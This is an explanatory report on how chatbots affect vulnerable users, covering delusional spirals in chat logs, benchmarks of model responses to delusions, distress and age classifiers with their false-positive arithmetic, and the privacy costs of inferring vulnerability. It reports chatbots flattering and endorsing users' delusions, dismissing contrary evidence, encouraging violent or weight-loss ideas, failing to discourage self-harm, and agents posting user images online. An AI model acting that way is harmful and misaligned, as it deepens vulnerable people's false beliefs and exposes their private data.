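Two other studies used the same chat logs, which contain roughly 391,000 messages and come from 19 people, many of them from the same support group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) described what the logs contain, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested how the users and chatbots influenced each other. Because the studies share data, neither can independently confirm the other.

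Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. An AI model labeled every message. On average, people endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages, and their chatbots did so in 29.4% of theirs. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than their users, which gives each message more room for a delusional claim, so their higher rate doesn't show that they led users into delusions.

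The model's labels are also only roughly accurate. In a small check, human raters agreed with the model on eight of the 12 user messages it had flagged as delusional, and on nine of the 12 chatbot messages. Labels for rarer behavior were less accurate. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, but when the raters checked ten messages the model had flagged as encouraging violence, they confirmed only three, so the true share could be much lower.

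All 19 people expressed a bond with their chatbot and treated it as a person in some way. This fits the Claude logs, in which emotional attachment was strongly associated with adopting a distorted belief. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in the conversations they already cared about most.

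The 19 people took part because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study doesn't measure how often chatbot users become delusional. It also has no logs from people who came to no harm. Chatbots praised or agreed with the 19 in most replies, but they may have done the same with thousands of people who were unharmed. Without medical records, the researchers can't tell how many of the 19 were already ill.

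### Whether influence ran both ways

A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may strengthen it, or may only repeat what the user would have believed anyway. Mehta and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities with a statistical model. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so, and the effect fades with every turn. The table shows how strong each kind of influence was at first (on a logarithmic scale), how many turns it took to fall by half, and how much it typically multiplied the odds of a delusional message.

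| Influence | Initial strength | Turns to fall by half | Typical effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

In Mehta and colleagues' model, users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. Removing the chatbot's effect on users made the model fit the logs significantly worse, as Dohnány and colleagues' theory of mutual amplification would predict.

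The largest typical effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. A chatbot's earlier replies remain part of the conversation and shape the next ones, so a chatbot that has confirmed a delusion once is likely to do so again. Training would therefore need to teach a chatbot to recover from a bad reply as well as to avoid the first one.

The model shows that chatbot messages help predict what users write next, but not that they cause it. If a conversation turns to a secret theory of physics, both sides will produce delusional messages for a while, and each side's messages will help predict the other's. The labeling could strengthen this correlation, because the AI model labeled each message with the three preceding messages as context. A delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

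Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that temporal order doesn't prove causation, and point out that radio and television have shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. An experiment could settle the question, but it would require deliberately feeding people's delusions. The labels also cover only what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

### Deferring only to agreement

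People with delusions may accept a chatbot's support for a belief while rejecting its objections. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009) write in *Understanding delusions* that a person with a delusion holds firmly to the belief despite evidence to the contrary. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, lists a bias against disconfirming evidence as one thing that makes people vulnerable to chatbots. Therapists have a similar problem. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

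This kind of selective deference would be easy to miss in an experiment. If a chatbot told a man with paranoia that his neighbors were harmless, he would probably ignore it, and researchers would conclude that he was hard to influence. If it told him that the neighbors were watching him, he would agree, but he already believed that. Researchers couldn't calculate the weight of advice in this case, because the advice matches his first opinion. The chatbot's agreement could still make him more certain, or persuade him to confront the neighbors.

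People with unreasonable beliefs probably vary in how much they resist disagreement. Kiran and Chaudhury distinguish delusions from overvalued ideas, which are unreasonable beliefs that the person still has some doubts about. One of the 19 people in the chat logs showed such doubt. This user believed the chatbot was sentient, but brought it articles and other people's accounts that contradicted that belief. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A better reply might have helped while the user was still looking for evidence on both sides.

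Psychologists have found that people with delusions tend to make decisions on less evidence than others, which is called jumping to conclusions. The usual test uses two jars of beads, one with 85 red and 15 blue beads and the other with the colors reversed. An experimenter draws beads from one jar, and the participant says when they have seen enough to decide which jar it is. People with delusions more often decide after one or two beads, though many wait longer and some people without delusions also decide that early.

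Deciding early is not always a mistake. After two red beads, the probability that they came from the mostly red jar is already 97%:

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

But that calculation assumes that the draws are independent, whereas a chatbot's replies build on each other.

Both habits could make a false belief harder to escape. Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spiraling gives equal weight to replies for and against a belief. However, a person who ignored the replies against it could become certain even with an impartial chatbot. This is still a prediction, because bead experiments measure how much evidence people want, not how much they trust a chatbot, and none of the surveys, records or logs included a test for either habit.

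### Mania

During mania, people have unusually high energy, need little sleep and often overestimate their abilities. They might welcome a flattering chatbot's praise and ignore any suggestion to slow down, much as people with delusions do. Jones and colleagues did not study mania, but their finding that confident people are harder to persuade is consistent with this.

Most of the direct evidence comes from single cases. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who became agitated, with racing thoughts and rapid speech, after long conversations with a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis but came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the chat log, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping too little and taking prescription stimulants,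 either of which can contribute to such an episode.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports a case in which the chatbot was again one influence among several. The patient's doctors did not consider it the main cause, but thought it had affected the patient's behavior and engagement with treatment. The effect on treatment is a separate danger from the delusion, because a patient who trusts a chatbot over a psychiatrist may refuse the care that would end the episode.

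Cause and effect are especially hard to separate in mania. Someone who is awake and full of ideas at four in the morning has few people to call, so long conversations with a chatbot may be an early symptom. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that illness leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

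### Differences between chatbots

If people with delusions mainly accept replies that agree with them, their risk depends heavily on how readily a chatbot agrees. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (April 2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues compared five chatbots by playing a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. They tested the chatbots' replies at the start of the conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 come from the same company, so a developer can evidently change how its chatbot responds to a delusion.

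However, newer models are not always safer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models on 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. On four measures of delusional behavior, Grok 4.20's rates ranged from 62% to 85%, compared with 12% to 52% for Claude Opus 4.7. Across all the models, neither size nor release date reliably predicted the results. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did about as well as Opus 4.7.

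Longer conversations also made the models in *DelusionEval* less likely to discourage self-harm. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to do so in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A test with a single message can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is. Even in a short test described by Psychiatric News, every version of ChatGPT that researchers tried gave inappropriate replies to psychotic messages at a rate they considered clinically unacceptable.

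No patients took part in these comparisons, so they show how chatbots behave but not how much that behavior affects people. For example, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models by sending each the same 30 messages, one a day. This makes the comparison fair, but the imaginary user sends the next message whatever the chatbot has said. When Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day, a real user might have felt abandoned, called a friend or opened a different chatbot.

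Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harm in the 86 reports that gave a date began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier conversations. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but chatbot use was also growing, and the support group began collecting reports in August, when people would have remembered problems from the previous few months best.

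### Depression and anxiety

The best evidence on depression and anxiety is about whether chatbots relieve symptoms, not whether people defer to their advice. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* reports that purpose-built chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa may ease symptoms of both conditions. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The trial compared the chatbot's users with people on a waiting list, so it doesn't show that the chatbot works as well as a therapist. Most people use general-purpose chatbots, which weren't designed as a treatment.

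Diel and colleagues found that problematic chatbot use, marked by dependency and withdrawal, correlates with mental health symptoms. As with loneliness, the symptoms could come first. Someone too depressed to see friends may talk to a chatbot because it takes less effort.

It is harder to predict whether depression raises deference. It might, because people who doubt their own judgment are easier to persuade. But a depressed woman who believes that she is a burden may dismiss a chatbot's encouragement and accept only replies that confirm her low opinion of herself. She would then resemble a person with a delusion, who defers to a chatbot only when it agrees with what they already believe.

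The closest evidence on anxiety comes from experiments by Gino and colleagues, in which frightened students followed advice more. This finding may not apply to anxiety disorders, because they last for months and people who have one may also worry about whether the chatbot is reliable.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder and eating disorders

Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) seek reassurance repeatedly. A man who fears contamination might ask a chatbot whether he could have caught a disease from a door handle. The chatbot correctly tells him this is very unlikely, and he feels better for a few minutes. Then he wonders whether he described the handle accurately, and asks again. Therapists usually encourage such patients to resist asking, because each answer brings relief, which strengthens the habit.

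The man's problem is almost the opposite of deference, because he can't accept a correct answer for long. An experiment that counted how often he followed wrong advice would not detect it. The harm comes from how many questions he asks, and a chatbot lets him keep asking after a tired spouse or friend would have stopped answering. It is unclear how common this is. Olsen and colleagues counted compulsive checking with a chatbot as a possible harm, but found fewer than five patients whose main problem was obsessions or compulsions.

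Accurate advice can harm people with eating disorders if they follow it. A chatbot that correctly explains how to eat 500 fewer calories a day may help a man whose doctor has told him to lose weight, but endanger a woman with anorexia. The advice could harm her more even if she defers to it no more than he does. She may also adopt the calorie target but ignore a warning not to go below it.

Chatbots may have worsened the eating disorders of the five Danish patients, but five cases are too few to show how often this happens. Buck and Maheux describe harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot made for people with eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States offered it to people seeking help, and in 2023 it encouraged strategies for losing weight. Its users had good reason to consider it an expert source, and so to follow its advice.

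## How systems infer that a user is vulnerable, and how often they are wrong

A chatbot would have to tell the overweight man and the woman with anorexia apart before it could give dieting advice only to him. Unless users describe their situation, a company has to estimate it from what they write and how they use the product. Such an estimate is called inferred vulnerability. The systems that companies have described mostly look for signs of distress in conversations and signs that an account belongs to a minor.

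### What the systems read

A detector that reads one message at a time can catch someone who writes plainly about wanting to die, but it will miss signs that emerge only from several messages. Reading more messages gives it more evidence, but also more harmless remarks to misread. For example, a woman might write on Monday that she has lost her job, and ask on Thursday how to find a new home for her dog. A system that reads both messages could flag her as possibly planning suicide, but she may just be moving to a cheaper apartment that doesn't allow pets.

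Systems that estimate age rely heavily on how people use their accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Character.AI at first judged age by the type of character a user chose to chat with, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reports that a later system used login information and activity on the platform. Google and Meta also use machine learning to look for teenagers among accounts registered to adults.

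Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. It says that its classifiers flag users who reveal in conversation that they are under 18, and that it is developing another classifier to detect subtler signs. In some US states, app stores also tell Anthropic when an account holder is a minor, according to the company's *Minimum Age Requirement Access Restriction*.

### From a score to a flag

A classifier is usually a small AI model trained on examples that people have labeled, such as messages with and without signs of suicidal thinking. It gives each new message or conversation a score for how likely it is to contain those signs. The company chooses a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity (the share of true cases the classifier flags) but reduces specificity (the share of non-cases it does not flag).

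How sure a system should be before it flags a user depends on what the flag leads to. On Claude's website, a flag for suicide or self-harm brings up a banner with helplines. Users can dismiss it, and it won't reappear for about two hours. A needless banner does little harm, and Anthropic writes in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity" to help. OpenAI is also cautious about age, and applies its protections for teenagers when it isn't confident that someone is an adult.

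A false alarm matters more when it reaches another person. OpenAI lets adults choose a friend or relative for the company to contact if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, automated systems look for conversations that suggest this risk, and trained reviewers must also find a serious concern before the company notifies the contact.

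The detector may be separate from the chatbot. Anthropic's banner comes from its own detection system, while Claude separately assesses the user as it writes. A user could therefore see the banner above a casual reply, or get a careful reply with no banner. A flag can also change the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions to steer Claude after a classifier raises a flag, though its example concerns spam and malware.

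Whether a detection is a mistake depends on what the detector is meant to find. According to its published protocol, Anthropic also wants the banner to appear when someone asks how to help a suicidal friend or works on fiction that centers on suicide. Showing it to a novelist who is not at risk is correct by that definition, but a false positive if the aim is to find people at risk. An accuracy figure for the banner would therefore be a poor measure of how well it identifies vulnerable users.

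### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures on how many users show signs of distress. The last column of the table applies these figures to the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026.

| Signs | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, if the share still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
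| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so the share of users in at least one of them is below 0.37%, the sum of the groups' shares.

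These estimates cover only what people reveal to ChatGPT, so they miss suicidal users who show no sign of it in their chats. They are also over a year old, and OpenAI warned at the time that they might change materially as its methods improved and its users' behavior changed.

False positives could also have inflated OpenAI's figures. Suppose a detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. If only 0.056% of users were planning suicide, it would flag about 0.05% of all users correctly and another 0.1% by mistake, for a total of 0.15%. OpenAI's announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how large this error is.

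### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." (Recall is another word for sensitivity.) OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The share of flagged users who really belong to the group is called the positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is how common the condition is:

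positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 0.15% of 1.2 billion weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, a system would need to find 1.8 million people. The table shows what would happen at three assumed levels of sensitivity and specificity, none of which were measured on any company's system.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
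|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1.6 million | 0.2 million | 12 million | 12% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1.6 million | 0.2 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.1 million | 0.7 million | 1.2 million | 47% |

In the first row, the detector correctly clears 99% of the people who are not planning suicide, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the true cases. Raising specificity to 99.9% removes nine tenths of these false alarms. A company could do that by building a better detector, as in the second row. If it only raised the threshold, the detector would also miss some true cases it had caught before, and the third row shows one possible result.

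These specificities apply to a person over a whole week, which is a demanding standard for a system that checks every message. Suppose the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a user sends 50 messages a week. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. But mistakes would cluster in users such as someone writing a crime novel, who would trigger the detector repeatedly, while most people never would. The share of users wrongly flagged in a week would therefore be lower than 5%, but still above one in 1,000.

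Evidence from research classifiers suggests that such accuracy is hard to reach. The AI model that labeled Moore and colleagues' chat logs flagged 15.5% of users' messages as delusional, and a small check suggested that about a third of those flags were wrong. If so, it wrongly flagged about 5% of all the users' messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of ChatGPT messages would raise about 500 false alarms for every true case. This estimate is very rough, and ordinary messages, such as requests for recipes, are probably easier to classify than messages from people in a delusional spiral. Still, a detector that seems acceptable on troubled conversations can produce mostly false alarms when applied to all users.

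A second check helps because it covers only flagged users, a much smaller group in which true cases are more common. In the first row of the table, 12% of flagged users are true cases, compared with 0.15% of all users. If reviewers recognized 90% of the true cases and 90% of the false alarms (again assumed figures), about 55% of the users they passed on would be true cases. The two steps together would find 81% of all cases, compared with 90% for the first step alone.

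Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* describes OpenAI's review team as small, and a small team could not review 13.6 million flagged users a week. OpenAI can have people check alerts to trusted contacts because the feature is optional and limited to serious concerns. Milder responses, such as a banner or a more careful reply, probably have to rely on the automatic score alone.

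### Testing the alerts from outside

Companies publish much more about how their chatbots respond to distress than about how well their systems detect it. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. That figure doesn't show how often the separate classifier would have triggered the banner.

OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive a notification in some high-risk situations. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, had testers explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it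 with 4,000 prompts*, describes one tester who posed as a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and another who wrote of needing a plan "to end it". Some of the conversations lasted an hour.

The number of accounts was small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each account had a one-in-five chance of producing an alert, 13 accounts in a row would produce none only about 5% of the time. Alerts did arrive for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations, and the institute concludes that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

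Waiting for more conversation history would reduce false alarms, since one dark message may be a joke or a song lyric, but it would miss a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis. The test can't show which part of the system failed, because the detector may have raised a flag that a later step didn't pass on. It also doesn't measure false alarms, so a system that alerted parents after every sad message would have passed.

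### Age prediction

Predicting that a user is a minor is easier than predicting that a user is planning suicide, because minors are much more common among chatbot users. In October 2025, when Character.AI announced that it would bar minors from open-ended chats in its app, they made up about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The only error rate to emerge for OpenAI's age-prediction system was leaked. According to Sherwood News's summary of a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the same report, puts the number affected in the millions. OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the current rate may differ.

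A 12% miss rate means the system detects 88% of minors. Its specificity, the share of adults it correctly leaves unflagged, is unknown. If it were 95%, then on an app like Character.AI, with 2 million minors and 18 million adults, the system would detect 1.76 million minors, miss 240,000 and wrongly flag 900,000 adults. About two thirds of its flags would be correct. For a detector of suicidal planning with the same accuracy, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct at 0.15% prevalence.

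TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with restrictions meant for teenagers. They can have the restrictions lifted by proving their age, and they have good reason to complain. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to report the mistake, so OpenAI hears much more about adults misclassified as minors than about minors misclassified as adults. A company that adjusted its threshold in response to complaints would gradually classify more minors as adults.

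Age predictions can also change. OpenAI's help page, updated in November 2026, warns that an account may move to ChatGPT for Teens, the restricted version launched in August, even after its owner has used the adult version. Repeated predictions give the system more chances to recognize teenagers, but also to misjudge adults who haven't verified their age.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found no sign of the first benefit. Over many days, its testers used accounts registered to adults, and none of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Adults pretending to be teenagers may have used the accounts at adult hours and in adult ways, so the system might work better for real teenagers than it did in the test. But the test suggests that stating an age in a chat doesn't reliably trigger a switch.

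Anthropic can ban users it suspects are minors. Its transparency page gives some figures on mistaken bans but doesn't break them down by age. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. That figure doesn't measure how often bans are mistaken, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and users who know they broke the rules have less reason to.

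The future of Character.AI's system is uncertain because the company is now in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general consider the company's limits on minors incomplete and warn that users could get around them or a buyer could reverse them.

### Uneven errors

An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a distress detector has a specificity of 99% across 1.2 billion users, but only 95% for a group that makes up 5% of them. Each week it would wrongly flag 3 million of the 60 million people in that group and 9 million other users. The group would receive a quarter of the false alarms, and its members would be about six times as likely as other users to be wrongly flagged.

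Dialect could cause such a gap if few of a classifier's labeled training examples come from people who say "I'm dead" when something is funny. The classifier may then treat the phrase as a warning sign. The people who label the examples can make the same mistake, and the classifier can learn it from their labels. Cultural differences can also lead to missed cases. Someone who describes despair as exhaustion or a weight on the chest may need help as much as someone who writes "I want to die", but a detector trained mostly on the second kind of message could miss the first.

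Disability could affect age prediction too. An adult with an intellectual disability may write simple sentences and ask about children's films, and someone whose illness keeps them at home may use a chatbot at the same hours as a teenager on vacation. Neither pattern is strong evidence of age once the reason for it is known, but the system doesn't know the reason.

Mistakes can also be harder for some users to correct. In *Help with age verification* (2026), a post on a forum for blind and low-vision people, a Claude user reports losing access after Anthropic found "signals" that a child had used the account. The user tried to prove their age with a face scan, but it failed every time. One post can't show how often this happens, and its author may not be blind. But positioning a face in front of a camera is harder for someone who can't see the screen, so blind adults could have more trouble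 than others correcting the same mistake.

To find these gaps, a company has to measure false alarms and missed cases separately for each group. A large and varied test set isn't enough if the results are averaged across groups.

### Distress is not deference

Even a perfect distress detector would not identify the people who defer most. OpenAI's three categories cover severe mental illness, suicide and self-harm, and emotional attachment, none of which depends on whether a user checks ChatGPT's answers. A detector based on these categories would miss a calm man who takes the drug dose ChatGPT suggests without checking it, but would flag a woman in despair who argues with every suggestion.

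Deference is also far too common for a distress detector to cover. Ordinary participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed most of the wrong answers they looked at, while OpenAI's distress categories together include fewer than one user in 250. A distress flag can still help identify people for whom a mistake would do serious harm, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are to accept wrong advice.

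Attachment comes closest to deference, because it was linked to adopting false beliefs in the Claude logs. A system could also look for deference directly by flagging users who ask the chatbot to make decisions for them, never question its reasons, or return to say they did what it suggested. Nguyen and colleagues' detectors for emotional deference worked roughly this way and did well on a fairly easy test.

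A chat log looks the same whether the user acts on an answer immediately or calls a pharmacist first. To find out how much can be inferred from the log, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to share their past conversations, then give them a puzzle test with planted errors, like Shaw and Nave's. If a detector could predict from those conversations alone who would follow the wrong answers, it would be measuring deference.

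## What inferring vulnerability costs in privacy, and what the law says

A detector that used people's old conversations to predict how readily they defer, or whether they are suicidal, would create sensitive information that they had never given anyone. The company could then store that information, act on it or share it, each of which exposes the user in a different way. Users who expect this may also say less, which would give the detector less data.

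### Facts that users never stated

Language models are good at working out personal details from ordinary writing. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 read people's Reddit comments and guess attributes such as their location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which language models predicted personality from social media posts about as accurately as models trained to do so.

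The newest results come from *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), which used 240 profiles from a national health survey of Americans. One AI model played each person in a conversation about mental health with a chatbot, and was instructed to treat personal details as private. Another model then read the conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, from age and occupation to depression and counseling, with up to three guesses at each.

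On average, the model found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 attributes. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The second figure overstates the model's accuracy, because some attributes have only two or three possible values. The model's first guesses were right for about seven attributes in a typical conversation. In the worst case, one of its three guesses was right for each of 15 attributes, which together described a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree, a hospital job, anxiety and depression.

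These figures mix deduction with simple reading. Users often stated their marital status outright, and the model's first guess at it was right 93.5% of the time. It did worse when it had to interpret what they wrote. When it placed users at one of three levels of psychological distress, which were equally common in the sample, its first guess was right 64.8% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Distress is one of the attributes closest to vulnerability, and a company that stored such guesses would often store something false about a person's mental health.

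Real users might reveal more or less than these simulated ones. The simulated conversations revealed mental health conditions more often than transcripts of real counseling sessions did (97.5% compared with 57.5%), and age less often (47.1% compared with 87.7%). Simulated users with little distress revealed as much as those with serious distress. If real people do the same, everyone whose conversations a system reads loses privacy, including the many who don't need its help.

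Companies can also learn more from an account than from one conversation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of exposure can build up as people return to a chatbot.

### Storing the information

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, it said it had steered the chatbot away from remembering health details unless users asked it to, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI now keeps some sensitive information on purpose. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a model writes for use in rare, high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, turning off memory doesn't disable safety features that draw on earlier chats, so users can't opt out that way.

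Anything a company stores can leak. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 user images on outside image-hosting sites. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026) reports that the company could not trace the images to individual users. A similar failure could expose a note that a user had talked about suicide, though these images may have had nothing to do with health.

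Courts can demand stored conversations too. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve even chats that users had deleted, an order that stayed in force until September. The court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people may wrongly assume their chats have the same protection as a conversation with a therapist.

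OpenAI has so far received few government requests for user data, considering that its service has over a billion users. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Investigators usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's account, but if a company labeled its users, investigators could ask for the accounts of everyone in a town whom it had labeled paranoid.

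Advertisers would also find such labels valuable. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' mental health information with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising, despite promising to keep it private. In most countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see since December 2025, though it excludes health and some other sensitive topics. Even this exclusion requires inference, because Meta's software must first recognize which conversations are about health.

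### Alerting other people

Adults have a fair amount of control over ChatGPT's trusted contact feature, because they choose whom OpenAI may alert. The contact has to accept the role first, and ChatGPT warns the user that an alert may follow. The alert gives only the general reason for concern, without quoting the conversation. But that reason is sensitive, so a false alarm could lead the contact to believe that the user is suicidal.

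Teenagers have less say. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations, and that alerts contain only what parents need to keep the teenager safe. Limiting the alerts doesn't help if the parent is the source of the danger. A violent father who learns from an alert that his daughter is in distress may guess that she has been talking about him.

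OpenAI notifies the police when it believes that a user poses an imminent and credible risk to others. Staff first read the flagged conversation and may look at the user's other activity, so a user flagged by mistake loses some privacy even if nobody calls the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many of these referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

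One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says the man is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which might show whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction.

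OpenAI has also faced criticism for not alerting the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized because the company had not warned the police about the killer's ChatGPT use. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Reviewers banned it but saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for alerting the police, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the same account.

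British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its failure to warn the police. No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). If one does, companies will have reason to report people on weaker evidence. Mass violence is so rare that most of the extra reports would probably be about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

### Proving one's age

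Adults whom a system mistakes for minors can usually lift the restrictions by showing an identity document or scanning their face. Doing so may link their legal name or face to an account in which they have discussed an affair or a suicide attempt, but if they refuse, they are left with a product meant for teenagers. On a large app, even a fairly accurate system could put hundreds of thousands of adults in this position.

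Companies that collect these documents can leak them. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord announced that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photos to review users' appeals about their age, so those affected could include people who had only tried to correct a mistake. An age-checking service can reduce the risk by deleting the document immediately and telling the chatbot company only that the user is over 18.

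### Speaking less openly

People may not hold back more from chatbots when a subject is sensitive, even though doing so could protect their privacy. In *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), 1,388 Dutch adults each imagined using a chatbot for two health conditions, one more sensitive than the other. They rated how likely they would be to share personal information, such as their medical data, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.61, and the sensitivity of the condition made no clear difference.

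Participants who saw more risks in using the chatbot were less willing to share, by 0.15 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of perceived risk. The link with perceived benefits was positive and three times as strong (0.45). Leaks of private information were only one of the ten risks on the questionnaire. The study measured people's opinions without trying to change them, and nobody actually shared anything, so it can't show what would happen if a company announced that it was looking for vulnerable users.

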